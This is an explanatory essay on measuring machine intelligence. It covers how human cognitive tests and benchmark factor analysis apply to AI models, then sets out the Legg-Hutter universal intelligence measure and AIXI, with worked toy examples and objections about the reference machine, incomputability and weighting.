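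A strong general factor justifies ranking models on benchmarks of this kind by a single number, because a model that beats its rivals on four of the tests will probably beat them on the fifth. It gives much less support for a single AGI score, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models and so cannot detect an ability that all of them lack. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model scored zero, that component would not correlate with anything, and the general factor could still capture 90% of the variation on the other tests. The single number would then rank the models correctly without showing that they all lacked an ability ordinary adults have.

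Another weakness of the comparison with people is that, unlike people, AI models don't develop separately. A few companies release successive models, train them on overlapping data, and try to improve their results on well-known benchmarks. As Krakauer notes, these shared methods and aims could produce positive correlations even if the models had no common mechanism resembling general intelligence.

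### Whether human tests measure the same abilities in machines

Psychologists use cognitive tests mainly to estimate broader abilities. People who are good at repeating a string of digits, for example, also tend to be good at many other things. These correlations were found in people and may not hold for machines. A teenager who gets the top mark in biology can probably learn chemistry too, but a model may get the same mark because its training data contained thousands of similar questions.

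A test can also measure a different ability in a machine than its designers intended. Khoja and Hiscott give the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when they saw the puzzles as pictures. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The picture version mainly revealed the models' poor vision, but it would have lowered their scores for reasoning.

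The categories may not suit machines. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate points for working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* warns that the distinction between short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may be irrelevant to AI. It therefore treats memory as a single faculty and measures only how well a system keeps track of information over time. A model that could not update its parameters but kept excellent notes might score well on this measure. Machines also have abilities with no close human counterpart, such as taking in text without seeing or hearing it.

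The main reply to these objections is the Levels of AGI principle that only what a system can do matters, not how it does it. If most adults can remember yesterday's conversation and a system cannot, the system falls short of the human standard, whatever we call the missing ability. The Raven's example fits this reply fairly well. The models could not solve the puzzles in the form that people solve them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they could not reason.

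The reply is weaker when a system passes. A pass matters mainly as evidence about similar tasks that nobody tested, and this evidence depends on links between tasks that may not hold in machines. Evaluators can strengthen the evidence by using private questions, several formats and small changes in wording. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend similar checks, and they usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

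A passed test is harder to interpret when the model used tools. If a model searches the internet for a historical date, its answer doesn't show whether it remembers the date, but banning tools makes the test less like real use. Krakauer compares such a ban to testing literate people without letting them write anything down. The Google DeepMind researchers would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison group the same tools. The software around the model can also affect the result, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

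The best evidence that a battery works for machines would be a link between test results and success in real work, the same kind of evidence that supports *g* in people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that researchers have yet to establish this link for its ten faculties. They would need to score many AI systems on the battery, give the same systems long and varied jobs, and check whether a weakness in planning or social cognition predicted which jobs went wrong.

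## The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, colleagues at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, tried to define intelligence without relying on a list of human abilities. They wanted a single scale that could apply to a person, a dog, a chess program or a machine unlike any built so far. Almost twenty years later, Legg helped draw up Google DeepMind's list of ten cognitive faculties.

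### From seventy definitions to one

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Some explain little. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. Lewis Terman called it the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which leaves abstract thinking undefined.

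Many of the other definitions of intelligence overlapped. Walter Bingham described it as an ability to solve new problems, and David Wechsler described it as an ability to act purposefully and deal effectively with one's environment. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want, whether good grades or a career in basketball.

Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in other people's definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, relates to success at some goal, and involves adapting to different goals and surroundings. They combined these features by defining intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They didn't list reasoning, planning or learning, but thought the definition covered these abilities because an agent without them would fail in too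 many environments.

IQ tests could not supply the reference scale because they only compare a person with other people. The original formula divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests place people on a bell curve with a mean of 100. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, thought a relative score would be a problem for machines, since some may perform many orders of magnitude better than others and new technology would keep changing the average. A program's IQ could fall just because other programs improved, whereas its score on an absolute scale would depend only on the program itself.

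Legg and Hutter also objected that standard tests mostly measure what someone already knows or can solve on the spot, so a fast learner with little schooling may do badly. They therefore wanted a measure in which the agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment and has to learn as it goes.

### Building the formula

An *agent*, written π, is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing keys. An *environment*, written μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

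This is the standard framework of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. Rewards are useful because nobody can explain a task in words to most programs, or to a rat, which is why animal researchers use food. The drawback is that an agent may do badly at a task it could have done because it never worked out what the task was.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads the toss will produce, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds, and an agent that keeps count will switch to guessing two.

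Which of two agents earns more total reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose a hasty agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while a patient agent earns 0.2 for 80 cycles of exploration and 1.0 after that. The hasty agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the patient agent overtakes it after cycle 640. AI researchers usually handle this with a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, a reward loses 5% of its value for each cycle of delay, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected any fixed discount factor because, for every planning horizon, some task needs a longer one.

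Their solution was to admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. One environment might pay out everything in ten cycles and another might spread it over a million, so each has its own timetable. The agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward:

V_μ^π = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

E is the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, since both the agent and the environment may behave partly at random. The limit on rewards also ensures the total exists. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023), which also considers negative rewards, describes an environment that gives rewards of −1 and +1 in turn forever. The running total alternates between −1 and 0, so it never settles on a value.

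Legg and Hutter chose every environment that a computer could simulate with enough time and memory as their "wide range of environments". An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. They considered including all possible probability distributions, but some have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them. Most distributions would also have hardly any pattern for an agent to learn. The restriction to computable environments may exclude very little that matters, because physicists have found no process in nature that a computer could not in principle simulate in this sense.

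This choice avoids arguments over which tasks a definition of AGI should include. A company cannot leave out Go to make its product look better, because the set includes every computable game. But because the set is infinite, equal positive weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count more than others.

Legg and Hutter based the weights on *Kolmogorov complexity* (K). The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen *reference machine*, a universal computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list of results can reproduce them. For an environment, K is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes it.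 This length, and therefore an agent's score, depends on the reference machine.

An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves it. This is the chance of getting the environment's shortest program by flipping a coin once for each bit. The agent's score, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

The Σ means that we multiply the agent's expected reward in each computable environment μ by that environment's weight and add up the results.

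### Why simpler environments count more

Legg and Hutter based these weights on Occam's razor, not on a belief that simple tasks are more important. An agent in an unfamiliar environment can usually think of many explanations that fit everything it has observed so far, and it cannot choose between them by observation alone. The usual advice is to follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

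IQ tests implicitly rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. We call 10 the right answer because "add two each time" is much simpler, and if we gave every continuation equal weight, no answer would be better than any other.

Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each, "Yes or no?" He hands over the note after a yes and pockets it after a no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying yes, but this time the man will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who never spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. A measure of intelligence should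 therefore reward agents that do what is likely to work, averaged over many environments. The weights 2^(−K) have this effect, because "yes always pays" takes a shorter program than "yes pays twelve times and then kills you" and so gets more weight.

An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. For example, an environment with intricate relationships between actions and observations is very complex, but if every action earns the maximum reward, it is also very easy. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns how complicated an explanation of the environment is.

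Any other set of non-negative weights gives a different measure of the same form. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* calls all measures of this form "weighted intelligence measures" and treats the Legg-Hutter score as the standard example.

### A world of four environments

A toy version with four environments, A to D, shows how the formula works. Their shortest programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, which are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. None of these programs is the beginning of another. The reference machine imposes the same rule on real programs, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The specialist has mastered environment D and earns nothing elsewhere, while the generalist earns 0.4 in every environment.

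| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Score Υ | | | 0.125 | 0.4 |

The specialist has the higher peak, but its score is less than a third of the generalist's. An ordinary average would also put the generalist ahead, 0.4 to 0.25. The Legg-Hutter score is a weighted arithmetic mean, like those evaluators use for ordinary test results, except that each environment's complexity determines its weight.

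A peak can still matter if it is in a very simple environment. A specialist that mastered A instead of D would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. But a peak in a complex environment adds almost nothing to the score, because an environment with a complexity of 30 bits has a weight of less than one in a billion, and the rules of chess surely need a longer program than that. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex.

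Taking an agent's maximum or minimum score across this set of environments would not distinguish between agents. One computable environment gives a total reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and another never gives any reward, so every agent has a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0. An average can still differ between agents because it also includes their scores in all the other environments.

### Ranking simple agents

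Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, but Legg and Hutter could argue about their order. They compared five agents.

| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Random agent | Gives every action the same chance |
| Deep Blue | Plays superb chess and can do nothing else |
| Basic learner | Records the average reward that followed each action after each observation; takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise |
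| Learner with more memory | Does the same, but its records cover the last two observations, actions and rewards |
| Learner that looks ahead | Has the same memory, but usually picks the action that promises the highest total over the next two cycles |

The random agent scores low because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Legg and Hutter rank it lowest, at least among agents that are not trying to fail. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an agent that does try to fail, choosing actions that minimize its reward. Getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest, because both require the agent to understand its environments equally well.

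Deep Blue also scores very low, since chess carries so little weight. The basic learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it scores higher because it can pick up elementary patterns in a huge number of environments. Legg and Hutter do not say whether Deep Blue scores higher than the random agent. That would presumably depend on what Deep Blue does when its input is not a chess position.

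The other two learners each overcome a weakness of the agent above them in the table. In one very simple environment, the agent can go up or down and earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The learner with more memory can discover that alternating is the best policy, but the basic learner cannot because it does not record its previous action.

That learner fails in an environment modeled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward in every cycle. Climbing earns nothing, but in the next cycle the agent slides down and gets a much larger reward. An agent that climbs and slides repeatedly earns more than five times as much as one that rests. The learner with more memory chooses actions by the next reward alone, so it stays at the bottom except when one of its random actions happens to be a climb. The learner that looks ahead can take into account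 the larger reward that follows a climb.

Most people would expect this order, but the argument for it is informal. Legg and Hutter reason that an agent with more memory can adapt to every pattern that the basic learner can, and to others, so it should score higher. But larger tables take longer to fill, and a slow learner loses reward when an environment gives most of it early. In both examples, the available rewards halve in every cycle, so less than a thousandth of the total remains after ten cycles. An agent would have to find the pattern almost at once to benefit from it. The ranking is more convincing for environments that give rewards slowly, and Legg and Hutter accept that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

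Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would rank on their measure. A person would spot the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that some machine learning algorithms might score as well as people do.

### How AIXI predicts and plans

The agent at the top of the scale is AIXI, which Hutter first described in 2000. It exists only as a mathematical definition. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with the easier case of an agent that already knows exactly how its environment works. If the agent's lifetime and choice of actions are both finite, it can in principle check every possible way of behaving and pick the best. This requires an enormous amount of computing but no learning. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it instead uses a weighted mixture of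 all the environments it might be in.

The mixture comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published a general theory of prediction in 1964. *Solomonoff's prior* gives a sequence of data the probability that the reference machine would produce it when running a program made of random bits. Short programs are more likely to arise by chance, so sequences with simple explanations get higher probabilities. A predictor then rules out programs whose output doesn't match the data. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that if a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a number of the order of √E.

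AIXI extends this method from passive prediction to action. In each cycle it does the following:

1. Take every program that could be the environment and give a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ).
2. Discard the programs that do not fit the observations and rewards so far, given the actions the agent took.
3. Work out the expected total reward of each available action from now until the end of the agent's life, using the remaining programs. Assume that the agent will also choose the best action in every later cycle, given what it will have observed by then.
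4. Take the action with the highest expected total.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits all of this into one line. The action a_k in cycle k of a life of m cycles is:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q: U(q, a₁…a_m) = o₁r₁…o_m r_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum gives the prediction by adding up the weights of all programs q that would make the reference machine U respond to the actions a₁ to a_m with exactly these observations o and rewards r. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating "max" and Σ signs represent the planning, in which the agent chooses its best action, averages over the possible responses, and repeats this until the end. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest value.

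Suppose a miniature AIXI in the four-environment world has two levers and can pull twice. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.2, but the right lever's reward depends on the environment.

| Environment | Weight | Right lever pays | Total if it pulls left twice | Total if it pulls right, then the better lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
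| D | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | 0.1875 | 0.4 | 0.4875 |

With only one pull, AIXI would choose the left lever, because 0.2 is more than 0.1875. With two, it starts with the right lever, because the first reward shows which environment it is in, and it can use that knowledge on the second pull. It does this without being programmed to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores only when it expects the information to lead to more reward, and stops once it is sufficiently certain, unlike agents that get a bonus for anything new.

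*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free". The main remaining choices are the reference machine and how much weight to give the distant future. Hutter's one-line formula settles the second by giving the agent a fixed lifetime.

### Why AIXI has the highest score

AIXI gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments, which equals its expected reward in the weighted mixture of those environments. Hutter defined AIXI as the agent that maximises expected reward in that mixture. In the lever example, the highest possible score is 0.4875.

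The measure shares its formula with AIXI because Hutter had constructed an ordering of agents to reflect AIXI's equations, and he and Legg derived the measure from that ordering. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. The case for the measure has to rest on the argument that led from psychologists' definitions to the formula, and on whether the measure ranks simpler agents sensibly. AIXI also gets the top score only if it and the measure use the same reference machine, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes.

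The agent with the highest average can still earn less than another agent in some environments. The miniature AIXI earns 0.2 in environment A and 0.3 in D, while an agent that always pulls left earns 0.4 in both. An agent that knew its environment in advance would average 0.6, but AIXI has the best average among agents that start without this knowledge.

AIXI also starts without any other knowledge. Hutter imagines it controlling a humanoid robot and concludes that without a teacher it would run out of battery, since it would have to learn to see, speak and move from scratch. Genewein and colleagues therefore warn against comparing an untrained AIXI with a trained language model. A fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but they argue that AIXI would eventually outperform it as the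 set of tasks became broader.

Researchers hoped to prove that AIXI was optimal in stronger senses. One was *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other agent has it too. If a rival behaves differently from an agent at some point, even a foolish agent, then some computable environment rewards the agent from that point on and gives the rival nothing. The rival therefore cannot do at least as well in every environment.

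Another hope was that AIXI would eventually learn to act optimally in any computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that this is false in general, because with some priors AIXI explores too little and never learns to do so. Suppose the agent can keep pulling levers forever but cares very little about future rewards. It then always chooses as if it had one pull left. It pulls the left lever, which gives the same reward in all four environments, so it learns nothing about which one it is in and has no reason to switch. In environment B, it will receive 0.2 per pull forever, even though another lever gives 0.5. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but it may remain wrong about those it never tries.

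These results weaken Legg and Hutter's 2007 claim that AIXI converges to optimal performance in every environment where a general agent can. AIXI still has the highest average performance, which puts it at the top of the Legg-Hutter scale. But that is a weaker property than people may imagine when they read that AIXI is a perfect intelligence.

### Why nobody can compute the score

The formula uses the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose such a program exists and is 10,000 bits long. We could then write another program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. Such a string must exist, because only finitely many programs have a million bits or fewer. The new program would be about 11,000 bits long, with 10,000 for the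 original program and perhaps another thousand for the search, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

Trying out all the short programs can turn up shorter and shorter programs for an environment, and so raise the estimate of its weight, but it cannot in general show that the shortest has been found. Some of the programs will still be running after a year, and one of them might yet print the string. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a running program will ever finish.

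AIXI inherits this problem, and its planning would be infeasible even if someone could supply every value of K. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses in each cycle, looking just 20 cycles ahead means considering 10⁴⁰ futures.

Some incomputable quantities are still *limit computable*, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess until it settles on the right answer, although we may never know when it has. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter later showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that exact AIXI is not. One reason is that when two actions are equally good, a program that keeps refining its estimates may never find out whether they are exactly equal or one is slightly better. This obstacle disappears if we accept any action whose value is within a small margin of the best, and they proved that such a near-optimal version is limit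 computable.

Ordinary programs can also score as close to AIXI as we like, at least when distant rewards count for little. Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with a program that is just a giant table of what AIXI would do in every situation during its first cycles, for as many cycles as needed. The table is finite, so a computer could store it in principle. The proof shows that a program with almost the highest score exists, but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

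Legg and Hutter did not think incomputability counted against their definition. They compared it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one that has no significant pattern. No one can test a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones and accept that they might have missed something. If they instead defined randomness as passing those checks, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter likewise wanted to keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better ways to estimate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes one such attempt.

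## Objections to the Legg-Hutter measure

By 2007 Legg and Hutter had presented their measure at several conferences, and their paper replies to the critics they met there. The most common complaint was that no equation could define intelligence. Legg and Hutter report that none of these critics could explain what was wrong with theirs, even when pressed. The most serious of the more specific objections concern how the measure ranks agents, because a scale with imprecise scores can still be useful if the ranking is right.

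### The choice of reference machine

The four-environment world shows how much an agent's score depends on the reference machine. On the original machine, environment A had the 1-bit program 0, and environment D had the 3-bit program 111. Suppose a second machine swaps these two programs and is otherwise identical.

| Environment | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
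|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Score on first machine | | | 0.125 | 0.4 |
| Score on second machine | | | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both agents behave exactly as before and earn the same rewards, but the specialist now wins.

The same thing can happen with the full measure. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how to build a universal machine that favours any environment we like. To favour chess, for example, the machine could follow three rules:

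1. The program 1 runs the chess environment.
2. A program that starts with between one and ten 0s, followed by a 1, never finishes.
3. Eleven 0s followed by a program for some ordinary machine run that program.

If the reference machine is changed so that chess has a complexity of one bit, chess gets a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs a program 11 bits longer than on the ordinary machine, so all of them together weigh less than 1/2,000. An agent's score then depends almost entirely on its result at chess, and Deep Blue easily outscores the simple learning agents that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

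The choice of reference machine can reverse almost any comparison between two agents. Leike and Hutter's result on Pareto optimality implies that if two agents earn different rewards in at least one environment, each does better than the other in some environment. Whoever chooses the machine can therefore rank either agent first by giving enough weight to an environment where that agent does better.

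Legg and Hutter warned that the choice of machine could affect how agents compare, and discussed limiting the machine's complexity. Hibbard argued that some limit is necessary because without one the measure can be biased towards a single environment.

### Why the usual guarantee does not help

Researchers who work with Kolmogorov complexity usually treat the choice of universal machine as a detail. One universal machine can run another's programs once given a translator, a fixed program that makes it imitate the other machine. If the translator is c bits long, switching machines raises an object's complexity by at most c bits. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the probabilities that Solomonoff's prior assigns to the same data under two universal machines likewise differ by at most a constant factor.

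This guarantee is useful for prediction. Leike and Hutter explain that when a predictor faces a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on its errors by only a constant. A thousand extra mistakes hardly matter over a billion predictions. However, Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never come to agree, although none of these sequences is computable.

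Changing the reference machine can change an agent's score by a constant factor large enough to cover most of the range from 0 to 1. Because the score is a single number, this factor doesn't become less important over a long run. A ten-bit translator between machines allows a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a score of 0.5 on one machine could be as low as 0.0005 on another. A translator between two ordinary programming languages would probably need thousands of bits.

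A very small change of machine can leave the ranking intact. On the first machine, the generalist gains 0.35 on the specialist in environments A, B and C and loses 0.075 in D. If no program's length changes by more than one bit, the gain is still at least 0.175 and the loss at most 0.15, so the generalist stays ahead. The swap reversed the order because it changed the lengths of two programs by two bits each.

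A further problem is that AIXI, unlike a predictor, learns only about the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter used this to construct a *dogmatic prior*, which can make AIXI imitate any computable agent, however foolish.

Suppose we want AIXI to keep pulling a left lever that gives an average reward of 0.2, although another lever might give much more. We invent an environment that behaves normally while the agent pulls left but never gives any reward again once it does anything else. We then choose a reference machine that assigns this environment about 99% of the weight. AIXI's expected reward is 0.2 for pulling left and less than 0.01 for doing anything else, so it pulls left. Pulling left never produces evidence against the invented environment, because that environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent does something else. AIXI would try another action only if its expected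 reward from the left lever became extremely low.

It follows that an AIXI built for one machine can score as close as we like to the minimum on another, and that any computable agent can score as close as we like to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes an agent that does nothing.

Another of their constructions shows the full range of scores that a computable agent can get. It uses an environment where one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings none. Hibbard's method could give this environment only half the weight, but Leike and Hutter can give it 99.9% because their weights can count every program for an environment, not just the shortest. Any agent that always starts with the good action then scores above 0.999, and any that always starts with the bad one scores below 0.001. Since the designer decides which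 action is good, the same computable agent can score almost 1 or almost 0.

For agents with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter found a machine on which every agent gets the same score. Each of its programs begins with a string of random bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions. The score averages over all possible strings, so the agent's choice of actions doesn't affect it.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped invent the measure. Their proofs rely on machines that nobody would choose for any other purpose, and they don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change how Deep Blue ranks against a simple learner. But a defender of the measure needs a principled way to exclude the strange machines, which is hard to find.

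### Looking for a better machine

One idea is to identify a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Müller, who imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely when the translator between the two machines was shorter. If the moves settled into a stable pattern, the machines that came up most often could count as natural, but no stable pattern exists.

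Hutter had earlier suggested accepting only machines that have a short translator to a trusted machine, and Leike and Hutter consider also requiring a short translator in the other direction. Someone would still have to choose the trusted machine, and the rule might accept machines with simple dogmas. In the lever example, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to describe little more than the trusted machine and the favoured behaviour, and "always pull left" is a very short description.

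Hibbard would write the environments in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, with both a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum stops a few tiny programs from dominating the score. Scientists describe the physical world largely with numbers, so short programs in such a language would tend to resemble the physical world. This is a sensible way to design a test, but the choice is openly based on our own world.

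Data could also guide the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives every universal machine an initial weight, then raises the relative weight of machines that predict a dataset well. As the dataset grows, the average extra error caused by the initial weights falls to zero. But Young also proves that any mixture of all the machines' priors is the prior of one universal machine. Averaging over machines therefore doesn't avoid the choice, because someone still has to set the initial weights. Data can correct a poor choice, but only for predicting more data of the same kind.

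Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) goes further and uses a language model as the reference machine. The programs are prompts in ordinary language, and a prompt counts as short if the model assigns its wording a high probability. The sequence "William I, William II, Henry I" then has a short description, "the kings and queens of England", whereas a bare computer would need a long program that spelled out the names.

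With a reference machine based on human language, the measure would probably rank agents sensibly on tasks that interest people. But it would fall short of the scale Legg and Hutter wanted, which favours no species or culture.

### The weight on simple environments

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the formula might still give simple environments too much weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, but Hibbard objected that Occam's razor is a rule about answers, whereas the programs in the formula represent environments, which are the questions. Longer programs tend to be harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight. With the existing weights, a lucky first move in a trivial environment can add more to the score than excellent play in a difficult one.

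The bias towards simple environments is partly unavoidable, because infinitely many weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero. Hibbard notes that, whichever reference machine is used, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score. Giving complex environments more weight therefore requires leaving out all those above some limit of complexity, so Hibbard proposed using only environments with a limited number of internal states. One estimate, that the universe can hold 10⁹⁰ bits of information, suggests that this limited set could still include every physical environment.

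The opposite extreme, giving every environment the same weight, would make the measure useless. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, each of which pays either 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally likely, each lever pays 1 in two of the four cases. If a second round has new payments, with every combination again equally likely, the first round gives no clue about it. Every agent therefore averages 0.5, however it chooses. Hibbard proved a general version of this for finite environments that never return to an earlier state. If environments of the same size have equal weights, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards.

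Hibbard's result is related to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that all optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Bruce Edmonds argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give all environments equal weight. This reply is correct, and Hibbard's result supports it by showing what would happen with equal weights. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that intelligence suits only problems that arise in worlds with regularities.

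Legg and Hutter allowed that some other theorem might limit the scores of computable agents. They added that if people scored above such a limit, this would prove that human thought contains something incomputable. Leike and Hutter later proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, which makes such a limit unlikely, at least when distant rewards count for little. Their proof does not establish how well agents of a practical size can score.

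The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the appeal to Occam's razor. They welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They also find "simplicity" too vague, and argue that scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side. For example, particles form molecules and planets, and people form families and nations.

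The example of particles and planets is a weak objection, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the length of the rules, and a few short rules can produce a very intricate world. Kolmogorov complexity also defines simplicity exactly, but only after someone has chosen a reference machine, so the charge of vagueness becomes the problem of how to choose one. The more basic objection, that nobody has shown simple environments to be more likely, still stands. Sterkenburg describes the usual view among philosophers and machine learning researchers that every learning method relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others.

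An argument based on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work shows that no computable predictor can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence in which each digit is the one to which the program assigns the lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. This sequence is computable, but the program never learns to predict it.

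Dominitz and Manski prefer a more cautious rule, which first discards any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and accepts that there is no uniquely best way to choose among the rest. This rule would discard no agents if applied across all computable environments, because every agent is Pareto optimal there. A complete ranking needs weights of some kind. But Legg and Hutter's argument supports favouring regular environments in general, not the exact rule that each extra bit halves the weight. A different rule could change the order of two agents, just as a different machine could.

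### Whether all computable tasks are the right set

A person who needs a safe ride home does not care how a driver would perform in most computable environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a self-driving car controlled by an untrained AIXI, which nobody should want to travel in because AIXI starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving system would be much safer, although it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

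Goertzel offered an alternative in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). It sought a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which combine some generality with specialisation in particular environments and goals. The proposal, *pragmatic general intelligence*, treats goals and environments separately. A chessboard is one environment, for example, but a player might want to win or to teach a child the rules. As *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) explains, the evaluator chooses a probability distribution ν over environments and another, γ, over goals. An agent's intelligence is its expected performance when these distributions supply the tasks:

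Π(π) = Σ_μ Σ_g ν(μ) γ(g) V_{μ,g}^π

V is the agent's performance at goal g in environment μ, over a period suited to the goal. The formula is still a weighted average, but the weights can reflect how often a task comes up or how much it matters instead of how short its program is. If people cared most about environment D in the four-environment world and gave it 60% of the weight, the specialist would score 0.6 and the generalist 0.4.

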